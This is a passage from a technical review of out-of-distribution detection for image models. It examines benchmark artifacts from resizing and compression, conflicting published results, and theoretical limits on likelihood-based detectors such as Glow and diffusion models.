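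*Out of Distribution Detection via Neural Network Anchoring* (2022) tested several leading detectors on LSUN against CIFAR using different resizing methods. Nearest-neighbour resizing, which copies the closest pixel and leaves jagged edges, produced unusually low error rates. Classifier-based detectors can evidently benefit from such traces too.

### Conflicting results on TinyImageNet

TinyImageNet makes up half of the near-OOD average for CIFAR-10, and published DiffPath results on it disagree sharply. Heng and colleagues report an average of 0.607 over CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet and 0.580 on CIFAR-100 alone, which implies about 0.634 on TinyImageNet. Javid, Shoushtari and González-Prelcic (2026), in *DUO*, list 0.554 for DiffPath on CIFAR-100 and 0.993 on TinyImageNet. They test on 500 images from each set, so chance could explain a difference of a few hundredths at most.

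*EigenScore* (2025) had already reported the same DiffPath figures, including the 0.993. Javid and colleagues follow its evaluation protocol and may have taken the figures from it, so the two papers may not be independent evidence for the 0.993.

Heng and colleagues used the ImageNet diffusion model at 64 pixels and say they applied matched resizing wherever it was relevant. Javid and colleagues' DiffPath uses a diffusion model trained on CelebA, and they resize images to 32 pixels "when necessary". CIFAR images are already that size, but TinyImageNet's are 64 pixels wide, so this resizing shrinks the anomalies and leaves the ID images unchanged. Matched resizing also shrinks TinyImageNet, but it then enlarges both sets, which may blur away the finest traces of the shrinking.

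The pattern of scores makes resizing the likely cause. With CIFAR-100 as the ID data, Javid and colleagues report that DiffPath scores 0.475 on CIFAR-10 and 0.995 on TinyImageNet. DiffPath separates both CIFAR sets from TinyImageNet almost perfectly but cannot separate them from each other, although their classes differ too. It is probably responding to some property of the TinyImageNet files that neither CIFAR set shares. With CIFAR-10 as the ID data, its scores are similarly split between two sets of scene photographs, at 0.618 on LSUN and 0.911 on iSUN.

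The change of diffusion model is a weaker explanation, because in Heng and colleagues' tests, switching from the ImageNet model to the CelebA model mainly improved the pairs that included CelebA. Still, the cause is not established, and establishing it would take a run that keeps the diffusion model fixed and changes only the resizing.

The discrepancy affects rankings. DiffPath averages 0.754 over the four near-OOD pairs in *DUO*, which puts it third of six detectors. It averages 0.515 on the two pairs that contain only CIFAR images.

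### DisCoPatch and the statistics of small patches

A much stronger result raises similar doubts. *DisCoPatch* (Caetano, Viviers and colleagues, 2025) reports an AUROC of 0.958 on SSB-hard and 0.943 on NINCO, with ImageNet-1K as the ID data. The best classifier-based detector in its comparison averages 0.897 over the two. DisCoPatch uses no class labels or OOD images, and its detection network has only 6.2 million parameters.

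DisCoPatch uses two networks in training. The first, a variational autoencoder, compresses images and restores them. It produces imitation patches of 64 by 64 pixels, some by restoring real patches and some from random noise. The second, the discriminator, learns to tell real patches from imitations. Restored patches usually lack fine detail, while those generated from noise often have too much, so the discriminator learns what range of fine detail is normal for ImageNet. At test time, DisCoPatch cuts 64 random patches from an image, scores each with the discriminator alone and averages the scores.

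The discriminator also relies on batch normalisation, a common type of layer that rescales each feature x:

y = γ · (x − μ)/σ + β

Here γ and β are learned constants, and μ and σ are the feature's mean and standard deviation. At test time, networks normally use values of μ and σ stored during training, but DisCoPatch computes them from the 64 patches of the image being tested.

Caetano and colleagues show how much this choice matters with a version that takes whole images. With the stored values of μ and σ, its near-OOD AUROC was 0.384, worse than guessing. When they instead computed μ and σ from batches of test images, each batch all ID or all OOD, the AUROC rose to 0.902 with 16 images per batch and to 1.000 with 256.

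Such a batch pools evidence from many images, so the experiment measures how easily the network can identify a dataset, which is much simpler than judging one image. At that batch size, the far-OOD sets reached 0.981, and the near-OOD sets were even easier to separate. If the separation came from differences in content, the far-OOD sets should have been easier.

The patch version avoids this pooling because all 64 patches come from the same image, so its AUROC of about 0.95 is a single-image score. But it too does better on SSB-hard than on OpenImage-O (0.944), one of the far-OOD sets.

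Image processing alters the kind of detail that DisCoPatch measures. Caetano and colleagues designed it mainly to detect covariate shift, and it separates ImageNet images from corrupted copies, such as blurred, noisy or recompressed ones, with an AUROC of 0.972. If a blurred photo of a dog should still count as normal, flagging it is a false alarm.

A detector this sensitive might also separate two datasets by how their images were processed, and the processing did differ. The ID images came from a copy of ImageNet already at 256 by 256 pixels. The researchers downloaded the near-OOD images from OpenOOD and resized them to 256 pixels themselves.

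The reported controls change the network. Replacing batch normalisation with group normalisation, which does not pool statistics across patches, lowers the near-OOD AUROC to 0.850, and using 4 patches instead of 64 lowers it to 0.903. Neither control removes differences in how the ID and OOD images were photographed and processed, so the high score could come from those differences or from content. DiffPath's 0.845 on ImageNet-200 calls for some of the same caution, because it involves the same two anomaly sets and a score that sums over every pixel.

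Research on detecting AI-generated images has the same problem. *Fusion Under Component Failure* (2026) describes a test collection in which all the real images share one JPEG quantisation table, which sets how coarsely the format rounds off detail, and all the synthetic images share another. A detector could therefore tell them apart from the file header alone. One detector scored 0.996 on this collection, and the paper leaves open how much of that score came from compression.

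The obvious remedy is to re-encode every file the same way. *How Fragile Are Training-Free AI-Generated Image Detectors?* (2026) did this with another collection, and the overall AUROCs of four detectors changed by at most 0.010. Differences in how files were processed therefore do not always inflate a score, and re-encoding is the only way to check whether they have.

Re-encoding does not erase the traces of earlier processing either. Compressing already re-encoded files further raised one detector's AUROC on images from the generator BigGAN from 0.879 to 0.979. The paper attributes this to how compression affects BigGAN's enlarged low-resolution images.

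### Putting the detectors on equal terms

Even on well-matched images, comparisons between diffusion detectors may be unfair, because the detectors use different pretrained models, noise levels and amounts of computation. Rouzoumka and colleagues, who also propose their own detector, designed the Mutualized Backbone-Equated protocol (MBE) to remove such differences. Under MBE, all detectors in a comparison are built on the same pretrained models (the "backbones") and use the same input preprocessing, data splits and noise scale. The protocol also counts how many times each detector runs the network per image.

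Matching the noise takes some care, because one family of models labels noise levels by step number and another by a continuous strength. MBE converts both to

λ = log(a² / b²)

where a is the strength of the picture in the noisy mixture and b is the strength of the noise. At λ = 0 the two are equal. At λ = 4 the noise has about 14 per cent of the picture's strength. Rouzoumka and colleagues found that large mismatches in λ could shift a detector's scores and lower its AUROC.

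The choice of pretrained model has a larger effect. DDPM-OOD, the detector by Graham and colleagues that restores images from many noise levels, averages about 0.55 under MBE. Heng and colleagues obtained 0.746 for it on nominally the same twelve pairs of datasets. Other detectors also score lower under MBE:

| Detector | Heng and colleagues | MBE, step-numbered model | MBE, continuous-noise model |
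|---|---|---|---|
| DDPM-OOD | 0.746 | 0.550 | 0.559 |
| MSMA | 0.945 | 0.792 | 0.796 |
| DiffPath with a CIFAR-10 model | 0.853 | 0.778 | 0.792 |

In Heng and colleagues' comparison, DDPM-OOD and MSMA use a separate model for each ID dataset, but the MBE figures in the table all come from models trained on CIFAR-10, even when the ID data are house numbers or faces. This undermines DDPM-OOD, because a CIFAR-10 model won't necessarily restore house numbers better than other images. Rouzoumka and colleagues also average the scores from the worst pair for each ID dataset. DDPM-OOD averages only about 0.32 on these, so on some pairs it ranks anomalies as more normal than ID images. Using a shared model trained on CelebA instead raises its overall average only to about 0.58.

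DiffPath loses less under MBE because it was built to use a single model for every dataset. Sharing a model makes the comparison more uniform but favours detectors designed to work that way. The 0.55 fairly measures how DDPM-OOD performs with a shared model, but it is a poor guide to how the method performs when used as Graham and colleagues intended.

Javid and colleagues report a third average for DDPM-OOD, 0.817. Their twelve pairs include CIFAR-100 as a fourth ID dataset and leave out Textures. This change does not explain the higher figure, because the difference is even wider on the nine pairs that both benchmarks share, where Javid and colleagues' average is 0.886 and Heng and colleagues' is 0.742. For CIFAR-10 against house numbers, one paper reports 0.944 and the other 0.390. Different pretrained models or implementations probably explain these differences.

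We can learn little about near anomalies from these averages in any case, because only one of the twelve MBE pairs, CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100, is a standard near-OOD test. MBE also equalises the detectors but not the datasets. If resizing has left a trace that separates the ID images from the anomalies, every detector receives it, and the detectors most sensitive to fine detail benefit.

### ID objects among the anomalies

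Some test sets also contain supposed OOD images that show ID objects, and a good classifier loses points for accepting them. *In or Out?* (Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein, 2023), which introduced NINCO, found that many detectors work better than earlier tests had suggested once such images no longer count as misses. But many combinations of detector and classifier also failed the paper's basic "unit tests", so contamination did not explain every failure.

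A short calculation shows the size of the effect. Suppose a share c of the OOD set really shows ID objects, and a detector scores these images like any other ID images. Ranking one of them against an ID image is then a coin toss. If the detector's AUROC on true anomalies is A, the benchmark reports

(1 − c) · A + c/2

With A = 0.95 and c = 0.1, the reported value is 0.905. A detector that responds to processing traces largely avoids this drop, because a cat picture from TinyImageNet carries the same traces as every other TinyImageNet picture.

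The formula limits even a perfect detector of new content to a score of 1 − c/2, so such a detector can reach 0.993 only if c is about 1.4 per cent or less. DiffPath scored 0.993. If its test kept the overlapping TinyImageNet images that Zhang and colleagues removed, content alone probably cannot explain that score.

Later test sets address both contamination and differences in source. *Revisiting Logit Distributions for Reliable Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) describes ImageNet-OOD, which has 31,807 images from 637 classes. Its creators took the images from ImageNet-21K to limit covariate shift, and people checked that none showed ImageNet-1K objects. Rozumnyi and colleagues' set of ImageNet labelling errors removes the difference in source altogether.

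### Controls for a fair comparison

A fair test would start from the original image files and put the ID and OOD images through the same resizing and compression. Because this cannot undo earlier processing, researchers should also check whether a simple statistic, such as the neighbouring-pixel score from *CSI*, still separates the two sets. If that statistic alone gives an AUROC well above 0.5, a detector's high AUROC on the same pair is weak evidence that it recognises new content.

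A more direct check is to test detectors on images from the OOD source that show ID objects. The TinyImageNet images that Zhang and colleagues removed show CIFAR classes but were processed in the same way as the rest of TinyImageNet. A detector that responds to content should accept the images that show its ID classes, while one that responds to processing would flag them too. The ImageNet labelling errors would make a similarly informative test for DisCoPatch.

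Researchers should test generative detectors both with a model trained on the ID data and with a shared model, because the two setups measure different things. They should also report results for each near-OOD pair separately. CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100 nearly meets the requirement for equal processing, so it is the more trustworthy of the two pairs in the CIFAR-10 near-OOD average.

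## What does overlap between normal data and anomalies rule out?

With a diffusion model trained on CIFAR-10, DiffPath scores only 0.604 on CIFAR-100. Perhaps some pictures in the two sets are so alike that no detector could tell which set they came from. Two distributions overlap if they put probability on the same inputs, and this limits every detector. But a detector's scores can also overlap heavily, meaning it gives ID and OOD inputs similar numbers, when the distributions hardly overlap. A better score would then separate the inputs, so the low result alone doesn't show that the distributions overlap.

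### The lowest possible error

Let p(x) be the density of the ID inputs and q(x) the density of the anomalies. A detector flags every input in some region A. It wrongly flags a share p(A) of the ID inputs and misses a share 1 − q(A) of the anomalies. The balanced error is the average of the two:

error(A) = ½ [p(A) + 1 − q(A)] = ½ [1 − (q(A) − p(A))]

The error is lowest when q(A) − p(A) is as large as possible. That means flagging exactly the inputs where q(x) is greater than p(x), because any other input would add more false alarms than catches. The largest value that q(A) − p(A) can take is the total variation distance, TV(p, q), so

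lowest balanced error = (1 − TV(p, q)) / 2

Identical distributions have a TV of 0 and an error of 50 per cent, the same as guessing, while distributions that do not overlap have a TV of 1 and an error of zero. The quantity 1 − TV is the amount of probability the two distributions share. If they share 20 per cent, no detector can have a balanced error below 10 per cent.

When a score reduces each input to one number, the scores of normal data and anomalies overlap at least as much as their distributions do. Any range of scores corresponds to some region of inputs, so a threshold on the scores can't separate the two better than the best region does. A better score could remove any extra overlap.

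### Why the best score is a ratio

AUROC depends on all thresholds, so the best score has to catch as many anomalies as possible at every false-alarm rate. Flagging a tiny region around x costs false alarms in proportion to p(x) and catches anomalies in proportion to q(x). The most efficient policy is to flag inputs in order of

S(x) = q(x) / p(x)

This is the Neyman–Pearson lemma of 1933. As *Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty* (2026) notes, no other score achieves a lower rate of one kind of error at the same rate of the other, so none has a higher AUROC. *Falsehoods that ML researchers believe about OOD detection* (2022) credits Bishop with framing OOD detection as a choice between two distributions, and adds that q is hard to obtain in practice.

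An unconditional generative model supplies only p. Ranking inputs by −log p(x) gives the same order as the ratio if q is flat, meaning that anomalies are spread evenly over the whole input space. *Breaking Down Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2022) shows that the exact ID density ranks inputs in the same order as an ideal classifier for separating ID data from uniform noise. For images, uniform noise looks like television static and little like a photograph of a camel.

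The density can also happen to be optimal, for example when q is a wider bell curve with the same centre as p. But Li and colleagues point out that, in general, p(x) alone gives no information about the ratio. They add that a change of coordinates, such as replacing every pixel value with its logarithm, changes p but not the ratio. Whether q counts as "flat" therefore depends on the coordinates used to describe the input.

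Detectors that measure distances in a classifier's features also lack q, and *FLatS* (2023) argues that most of them in effect assume anomalies are uniformly distributed. But they assume this over features instead of pixels, which can matter a lot, as the following example shows.

### A worked example

Suppose each input has d independent coordinates. One of them, s, represents what the picture shows. It follows N(0, 1), the normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, for ID inputs and N(3, 1) for anomalies. The other coordinates follow N(0, 1) in both groups, so they don't help distinguish anomalies from ID inputs.

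These other coordinates contribute the same factor to p and to q, so they cancel in the ratio:

q(x)/p(x) = exp(−(s − 3)²/2) / exp(−s²/2) = exp(3s − 4.5)

The ratio exceeds 1 when s is above 1.5. An ID input has a 6.7 per cent chance of scoring above 1.5, and an anomaly has the same chance of scoring below it, so the lowest possible balanced error is 6.7 per cent in any number of dimensions. The AUROC is the probability that a random anomaly has a higher s than a random ID input. The anomaly's s minus the ID input's s follows N(3, 2), so the AUROC is Φ(3/√2) = 0.983, where Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function.

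A detector without q doesn't know whether anomalies have unusually high or unusually low values of s. It could still use the ID density of s alone, which falls as |s| grows. This ranks a pair correctly when s_OOD² is greater than s_ID², or equivalently when

(s_OOD − s_ID)(s_OOD + s_ID) > 0

The two factors are independent and both are N(3, 2). Their product is positive if both are positive or both are negative, so

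AUROC of |s| = 0.983² + 0.017² = 0.967

Not knowing the direction of the shift costs only 0.016. Not knowing which coordinate matters costs far more. The exact ID likelihood of the whole input gives the score

−log p(x) = ½ ‖x‖² + constant

The squared length ‖x‖² has mean d and variance 2d for ID inputs, and mean d + 9 and variance 2d + 36 for anomalies. The difference for a random pair is roughly normal with mean 9 and variance 4d + 36, which gives

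AUROC ≈ Φ(9 / √(4d + 36))

In 100 dimensions this is Φ(0.43), or about 0.67. In 3,072 dimensions, the number of values in a CIFAR image, it is Φ(0.08), or about 0.53.

| Score | AUROC, 100 dimensions | AUROC, 3,072 dimensions |
|---|---|---|
| Ratio q/p | 0.983 | 0.983 |
| Size of the semantic coordinate, \|s\| | 0.967 | 0.967 |
| Exact ID likelihood | 0.67 | 0.53 |

The likelihood fails because being anomalous adds an average of 9 to a sum whose standard deviation among ID inputs is about 78. In 3,072 dimensions the two distributions overlap by only 13 per cent, but the distributions of their likelihood scores overlap by about 95 per cent, so even the best threshold on the likelihood has a balanced error of about 48 per cent. Real images are messier, since their content isn't confined to one coordinate and their pixels are far from independent, but the example shows that a perfect model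 of p can be nearly useless for detecting anomalies that are easy to detect in other ways.

### Every score has a blind spot

The score |s| works only because the anomalies differ in s. If they were shifted by 3 in some other coordinate, |s| would score exactly 0.5, while the likelihood would still score 0.53. The likelihood depends on every coordinate in the same way, so it detects a shift of this size weakly but equally well in any of them.

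*Understanding Failures in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Generative Models* (Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath, 2021) proves that every score fails on some anomalies, even a score computed from exact knowledge of p. The proof constructs a new distribution by moving probability between inputs that share the same score. This leaves the distribution of scores identical to that of the ID data, so the AUROC is 0.5. The construction requires a score that gives the same value to many different inputs, as practically every score does.

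They illustrate this with a two-dimensional normal distribution whose density depends only on the distance from the centre. One set of anomalies comes from reflecting the points in two opposite quadrants into the other two. Another comes from rotating each point about the centre until it lies on one diagonal line. Neither operation changes any point's distance from the centre, so the likelihood can't detect either set.

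These two sets overlap with the ID data to very different degrees. The lowest balanced error is 25 per cent for the reflected points and zero for the diagonal, since an ID point has no chance of falling exactly on a given line. The diagonal also contradicts another of the paper's propositions, that some error is inevitable whenever anomalies fall inside the support of the ID data, the region where ID inputs can occur. The proposition needs the stronger condition that both distributions put positive probability on the same set of inputs.

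*GradPCA* (2025) contains a similar theorem for detectors that return only yes or no. Jaziri and colleagues extend the result to several kinds of anomaly, showing that two different OOD distributions can produce identical scores. In their tests on CIFAR-10, common detectors separated most anomalies from ID data well, but gave heavily overlapping scores to different kinds of anomaly, such as butterflies and corrupted CIFAR images.

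These theorems mean that a detector needs some assumption about which anomalies will occur. They apply equally to classifiers and generative models, so they can't explain why classifiers do better on near anomalies. Their advantage has to come from how well each detector's assumptions fit the anomalies in the tests.

### Is a misestimated model to blame?

Generative models trained on CIFAR-10 often assign higher likelihood to images of house numbers than to CIFAR-10 images. Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath reject the explanation that the true CIFAR-10 density is high at house numbers but over a region so small that a sample almost never falls there. They would not expect to draw a house number from the CIFAR-10 distribution even with infinitely many samples, so they consider it reasonable to treat the two supports as disjoint. If the supports are disjoint, the exact density is zero at every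 house number, the exact likelihood has an AUROC of 1, and any detection failure must come from an error in the model.

The error need not be large. In their calculation, the ID data are a million equally likely images, and the anomalies are 10,000 other images. A model that assigns 1 per cent of its probability to the anomalies makes each of them slightly more likely than any ID image. Its average log-likelihood on ID images falls only from −13.8155 to −13.8255, and 99 per cent of the images it generates are still ID.

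They also tested whether an existing architecture could avoid the problem. PixelCNN++ trained in the usual way on Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing images, had an AUROC of 0.097 against handwritten digits, so it almost always ranked the digits as more normal than the clothing. When training also lowered the likelihood of digits, the AUROC rose to 1.000, and the average log-likelihood of clothing fell only from −1,550 to −1,562. The architecture can evidently represent a density that separates the two sets, but it had to be trained on the anomalies themselves to find it.

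In the Gaussian example, the likelihood scores only 0.53 even though the model is exact and the true overlap is small, so misestimation is not the only possible cause of poor detection. The score of an exact model could even fall far below 0.5 if the anomalies also varied slightly less than ID inputs in the other coordinates, because they would then lie closer to the centre and have higher likelihoods. The example does not contradict the argument of Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath, which assumes disjoint supports, because normal distributions have positive density everywhere.

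They acknowledge that when supports overlap, a wrong model can detect anomalies better than a perfect one. To demonstrate this, they treated a pretrained Glow model as the true distribution and briefly trained a second Glow on 40,000 of its samples. With photographs of faces as the anomalies, the true model had an AUROC of 0.96 and the second model had 0.98. Li and colleagues give a simpler example, with ID data from N(0, 1), anomalies from N(2, 1) and a model N(μ, 1). The exact model, with μ = 0, has an AUROC of 0.855. As μ moves towards minus infinity, the model becomes arbitrarily bad, but its AUROC rises towards 0.921, the best possible.

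The dispute is therefore about whether the true density at the anomalies is exactly zero or just very small. A modified Gaussian example suggests that this distinction may matter little in practice. If we remove all ID inputs with s above 1.5 and all anomalies with s below 1.5, the distributions no longer overlap, and the exact ID density gives an AUROC of 1. If the model is instead the original normal density, the AUROC in 3,072 dimensions drops back to about 0.54.

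That model is misestimated, but its average log-likelihood on ID inputs is only −log Φ(1.5) = 0.07 below the exact value. Researchers often report image likelihoods in bits per dimension, to two decimal places. For a CIFAR-sized image, a difference of 0.01 bits per dimension is about 21 in log-likelihood, roughly 300 times this error. So even if Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath are right about the supports, which they call an untestable assumption, it may be unrealistic to improve the model until its likelihood detects the anomalies. Scoring by |s| would solve the problem in both versions of the example.

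### Can a detector learn from normal data alone?

In *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?*, Fang, Li and colleagues (2022) asked when a detector trained only on ID data can approach the lowest possible error as the data grow. They call detection learnable if one training procedure achieves this for every pair of ID and OOD distributions in a given family. They prove that detection is not learnable if any pair in the family overlaps, even slightly, provided that some available detector makes no errors on ID data and another makes none on anomalies.

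The proof depends on the share of anomalies among the test inputs, α, which the ID training data do not reveal. Once trained, a detector has a fixed false-alarm rate a and a fixed miss rate b, so its total error is

(1 − α)a + αb

which is a straight line in α. In the Gaussian example, the lowest possible error is zero when there are no anomalies, because a detector can accept everything. It is also zero when all inputs are anomalies, because a detector can flag everything. Halfway between, it is 6.7 per cent. No straight line passes through all three points, so no single detector can be optimal for every α.

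A threshold of 1.5 on s does not meet this demanding standard, although it makes the right decision 93 per cent of the time. The impossibility results also extend to AUROC, even though AUROC does not depend on α, because different anomalies can require different scores (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2024, *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*).

Suppose the anomalies in the Gaussian example may have a mean s of either 3 or −3. The best score is s in the first case and −s in the second, and each has an AUROC of 0.983. No single score can average more than 0.967 over the two cases, which |s| achieves. Detection is therefore not learnable in this family, even though |s| falls only 0.016 short of the optimum. Overlap prevents a detector from being optimal for every kind of anomaly, but the detector can still be very good.

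Disjoint supports do not guarantee learnability either. Fang and colleagues proved this for models of limited capacity. Garov and Chaudhuri (2025) proved it with no limit on the model in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, disproving a conjecture from the earlier work. A finite training set could have come from infinitely many distributions of normal data, so an unseen input between two training images might be normal or anomalous.

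Garov and Chaudhuri show that detection becomes learnable again if the two supports are at least some minimum distance apart, or if they are disjoint and the density on either side is sufficiently smooth. The amount of data needed may still depend on the particular distributions. If the ID supports also have bounded size, the same amount of data is enough for all the distributions.

The minimum distance reasonably describes far anomalies. Fang and colleagues find that the nearest-neighbour detector approaches the optimum in that setting, under some further conditions. They note that some near-OOD tasks may involve overlap but leave open whether near anomalies are learnable. They list CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100 as a near-OOD benchmark.

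They prove that when the ID data form a single class, overlap with anomalies always makes detection unlearnable for standard neural networks. With several classes, they conjecture that some overlapping cases are learnable, and they recommend the multi-class setting if overlap is unavoidable. This is weak support for the idea that labels help, because the conjecture relies on ID classes overlapping with one another rather than on better features. When ID classes overlap, even the best classifier makes mistakes, and a condition of the impossibility theorem no longer holds.

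### How much do CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 overlap?

Nobody knows p and q for these datasets, so nobody can calculate their overlap directly. But any detector's AUROC sets a limit on it. Let v = 1 − TV be the probability that the two distributions share. At every threshold, the share of anomalies caught can exceed the share of false alarms by at most 1 − v. This excludes a triangle of area v²/2 from the space under the ROC curve, so

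AUROC ≤ 1 − v²/2, and therefore v ≤ √(2(1 − AUROC))

The best network in Fort and colleagues' experiments had an AUROC of 0.985 with CIFAR-10 as the normal data and CIFAR-100 as the anomalies. The two distributions therefore share at most about 17 per cent of their probability, and the best possible detector has a balanced error of at most 8.7 per cent. Fort and colleagues also sorted images by eye, and their AUROC of about 0.96 gives a looser limit of 14 per cent on that error.

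That network may have learned about the anomalies during pretraining, but the limit still holds. If any detector can separate the pictures, they contain enough information to be separated, however the detector learned to do it. The true overlap may be much smaller than the limit, because the calculation treats all of the network's mistakes as unavoidable. The overlap is probably not zero, though, since a blurry CIFAR-100 pickup truck at 32 by 32 pixels can look a lot like a CIFAR-10 truck.

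The best possible AUROC on this pair is thus at least 0.985, and DiffPath scores 0.604. True overlap between the normal data and the anomalies can account for at most 0.015 of DiffPath's shortfall from a perfect score. The rest, about 0.38, comes from overlap between the scores DiffPath assigns to the two datasets.

In *Can We Ignore Labels in Out-of-Distribution Detection?*, Yang, Yu and Desell (2025) hold out a random quarter of a dataset's classes as anomalies. In a dataset of facial expressions, for example, the same face might appear with both a known and an unknown expression. They consider this overlap much greater than that between CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. A diffusion detector that fills in masked regions scored 0.55 on facial expressions, 0.54 on car models and 0.53 on foods, while the maximum softmax probability of a classifier scored 0.71, 0.69 and 0.79.

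The overlap they describe is in visible features. Their theory assumes that a picture determines its label, so no picture can belong to both a known and an unknown class, and the two distributions share no probability. Their theorem on the "unavoidable risk" of overlap shows that any finite training set may lack some class, but it does not show that a perfect detector is impossible, even on these datasets.

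Overlap can also arise inside a network, when its features discard what distinguishes the anomalies. To measure this, Li and colleagues trained a linear classifier on the features of both ID and OOD images, whereas an ordinary detector is trained without the OOD images. With ImageNet-1K as the ID data and ImageNet-OOD as the anomalies, the classifier's AUROC was below 0.95 even on features from the largest DINOv2 model. They call this error irreducible for any detector that uses those features, which is somewhat too strong because a nonlinear classifier might extract more from them. In any case, the limit comes from the network rather than the images.

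## Why does an accurate density model miss near anomalies?

A likely reason generative detectors confuse CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 is that most generative models are trained by maximum likelihood, and very little of that objective depends on what an image shows. The two datasets overlap too little to explain the confusion.

### How many bits does the class take?

Each of the 3,072 colour values in a CIFAR-10 image takes 8 bits to store without compression. A higher likelihood means a shorter code, and bits per dimension is the average code length per colour value. The Glow model in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* (Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues, 2018) averaged 3.464 bits per dimension on CIFAR-10 test images, or about 10,600 bits per image. A better model that averaged 2.9 would use about 8,900.

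Naming one of ten equally common classes takes log₂ 10 = 3.3 bits, about 0.04 per cent of those 8,900 bits. If the labels were supplied separately, even a perfect model's code would shorten by at most 3.3 bits per image on average, or 0.001 bits per dimension. A model could shorten its code as much by predicting the texture of grass slightly better. Maximum likelihood counts all such reductions equally, so training puts little pressure on the model to encode the class.

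This doesn't show that the model fails to encode the class. Suppose an image consists of 16 patches that each reveal the class but are otherwise unrelated. A model that treats the patches as independent effectively encodes the class 16 times instead of once, which wastes 15 × 3.3 ≈ 50 bits. Recognising the object can therefore save more than 3.3 bits, although 50 bits is still under 1 per cent of the total.

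Trained models do capture some of this structure. Glow encodes an image at three scales, from fine to coarse. In *Understanding Anomaly Detection with Deep Invertible Networks*, Schirrmeister, Zhou and colleagues (2020) combined the coarsest part of one image's code with the two finer parts of another's and decoded the result. In their examples, which pair a CIFAR-10 image with a house number, the coarsest part alone determined what the decoded picture showed. The code contains information about the object, but the likelihood adds it to thousands of bits of pixel detail.

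### Two different failures

The best-known failure of likelihood concerns far anomalies. Nalisnick and colleagues found that their model trained on CIFAR-10 needed only 2.389 bits per dimension for images of house numbers (SVHN), so it gave them higher likelihoods than CIFAR-10 images. The difference is about 3,300 bits per image, a thousand times the number of bits needed to specify an image's class. Images of a single colour needed only 0.589 bits per dimension.

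PixelCNN and variational autoencoders showed the same inversion. It persisted throughout Glow's training, so stopping early would not have prevented it. Averaging the likelihoods of five separately trained models made almost no difference. The inversion occurred in only one direction, since a Glow trained on house numbers did not assign higher likelihoods to CIFAR-10 images than to house numbers.

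In 2024, Heng and colleagues reported the inversion in a diffusion model trained on CIFAR-10, whose likelihood had an AUROC of 0.091 against SVHN. Javid and colleagues later obtained 0.545 on the same pair, so the size of the effect in diffusion models is uncertain. The results might differ because of the model or the way the likelihood bound was computed. The evidence for Glow and PixelCNN++ is more consistent, and includes measurements by Schirrmeister and colleagues and by Serrà, Álvarez and colleagues in *Input complexity and out-of-distribution detection with likelihood-based generative models* (2019).

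| Model trained on CIFAR-10 | Source | AUROC, SVHN | AUROC, CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Glow | Serrà and colleagues | 0.083 | 0.582 |
| Glow | Schirrmeister and colleagues | 0.088 | 0.517 |
| PixelCNN++ | Serrà and colleagues | 0.083 | 0.526 |
| PixelCNN++ | Schirrmeister and colleagues | 0.126 | 0.517 |
| Diffusion | Heng and colleagues | 0.091 | 0.521 |
| Diffusion | Javid and colleagues | 0.545 | 0.558 |

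Reversing the likelihood score would raise the AUROC on house numbers from 0.09 to 0.91. But the reversed score would accept random noise, which the ordinary likelihood detects perfectly, so whoever chose the score would have to know in advance which kind of anomaly to expect. On CIFAR-100, the likelihood carries almost no information in either direction, with an AUROC of 0.52, or 0.48 when reversed.

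These failures need different explanations. House numbers get higher likelihoods than they should, while a new class of animal or vehicle barely changes the likelihood. Most published explanations address the inversion seen with house numbers, and some explain more about near anomalies than others.

### Does the likelihood measure complexity?

Serrà and colleagues ranked a dozen datasets by their likelihood under a Glow model trained on CIFAR-10. Constant images had the highest likelihood, followed by handwritten characters, digits and clothing on plain backgrounds, and random noise had the lowest. The likelihood seemed to rise as images became simpler.

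To test this, they took images of random noise, averaged the pixels in blocks of increasing size, and enlarged the results back to 32 by 32 pixels. Only the coarseness of the noise changed, and the likelihood rose steadily as the blocks grew. Across all the datasets, the correlation between an image's likelihood and its size after lossless compression was also below −0.9. A file compressor not trained on CIFAR-10 would therefore detect anomalies about as well as the trained model.

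Their remedy is to subtract the compressed size L(x), also in bits per dimension:

S(x) = −log₂ p(x) − L(x)

This raised Glow's AUROC from 0.083 to 0.950 on house numbers and from 0.582 to 0.736 on CIFAR-100. PixelCNN++'s AUROC on CIFAR-100 rose only from 0.526 to 0.535.

The AUROC of 0.736, the highest listed earlier for a flow on this pair, is probably too high. Serrà and colleagues compared the anomalies with CIFAR-10 images that the model had trained on. When they used held-out CIFAR-10 images as the "anomalies", the same score had an AUROC of 0.618, so about half of the margin over chance appears even when nothing is anomalous. Schirrmeister and colleagues, who criticised this choice of data, obtained 0.573 for Glow on CIFAR-100 with a different compressor.

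The correction can also overshoot. Heng and colleagues report that a diffusion model trained on house numbers, with CIFAR-10 images as the anomalies, has an AUROC of 0.990 using the plain likelihood and 0.080 using the corrected one.

Complexity nevertheless explains both failures of the plain likelihood. House numbers are simpler than CIFAR-10 images, so a score that mostly measures complexity ranks them as more normal. CIFAR-100 images are about as complex as CIFAR-10 images, so the same score cannot separate the two sets. Correcting for complexity fixes the first problem but doesn't add information about which objects an image shows.

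In diffusion models, image complexity affects the likelihood mainly at low noise levels. *Likelihood-based Out-of-Distribution Detection with Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models* (2023) reports that complexity dramatically affects what these levels contribute to the likelihood bound. At these levels most of the image is still visible, and the denoiser only has to separate noise from fine detail.

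### How flows predict pixels from their neighbours

The correlation with complexity doesn't explain how a model trained on animals and vehicles comes to encode house numbers so cheaply. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2020), in *Why Normalizing Flows Fail to Detect Out-of-Distribution Data*, looked for the mechanism inside flows such as Glow. Many flows consist of coupling layers. Each layer masks part of the image and transforms it using the rest:

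output = (masked pixels + shift) × exp(scale)

A small network computes the shift and the scale from the visible pixels. Larger scales raise the likelihood directly, but they also magnify any part of the masked pixels that the shift doesn't cancel, and large outputs lower the likelihood. The likelihood is therefore highest when the shift is close to minus the masked pixels, which requires the network to predict them accurately.

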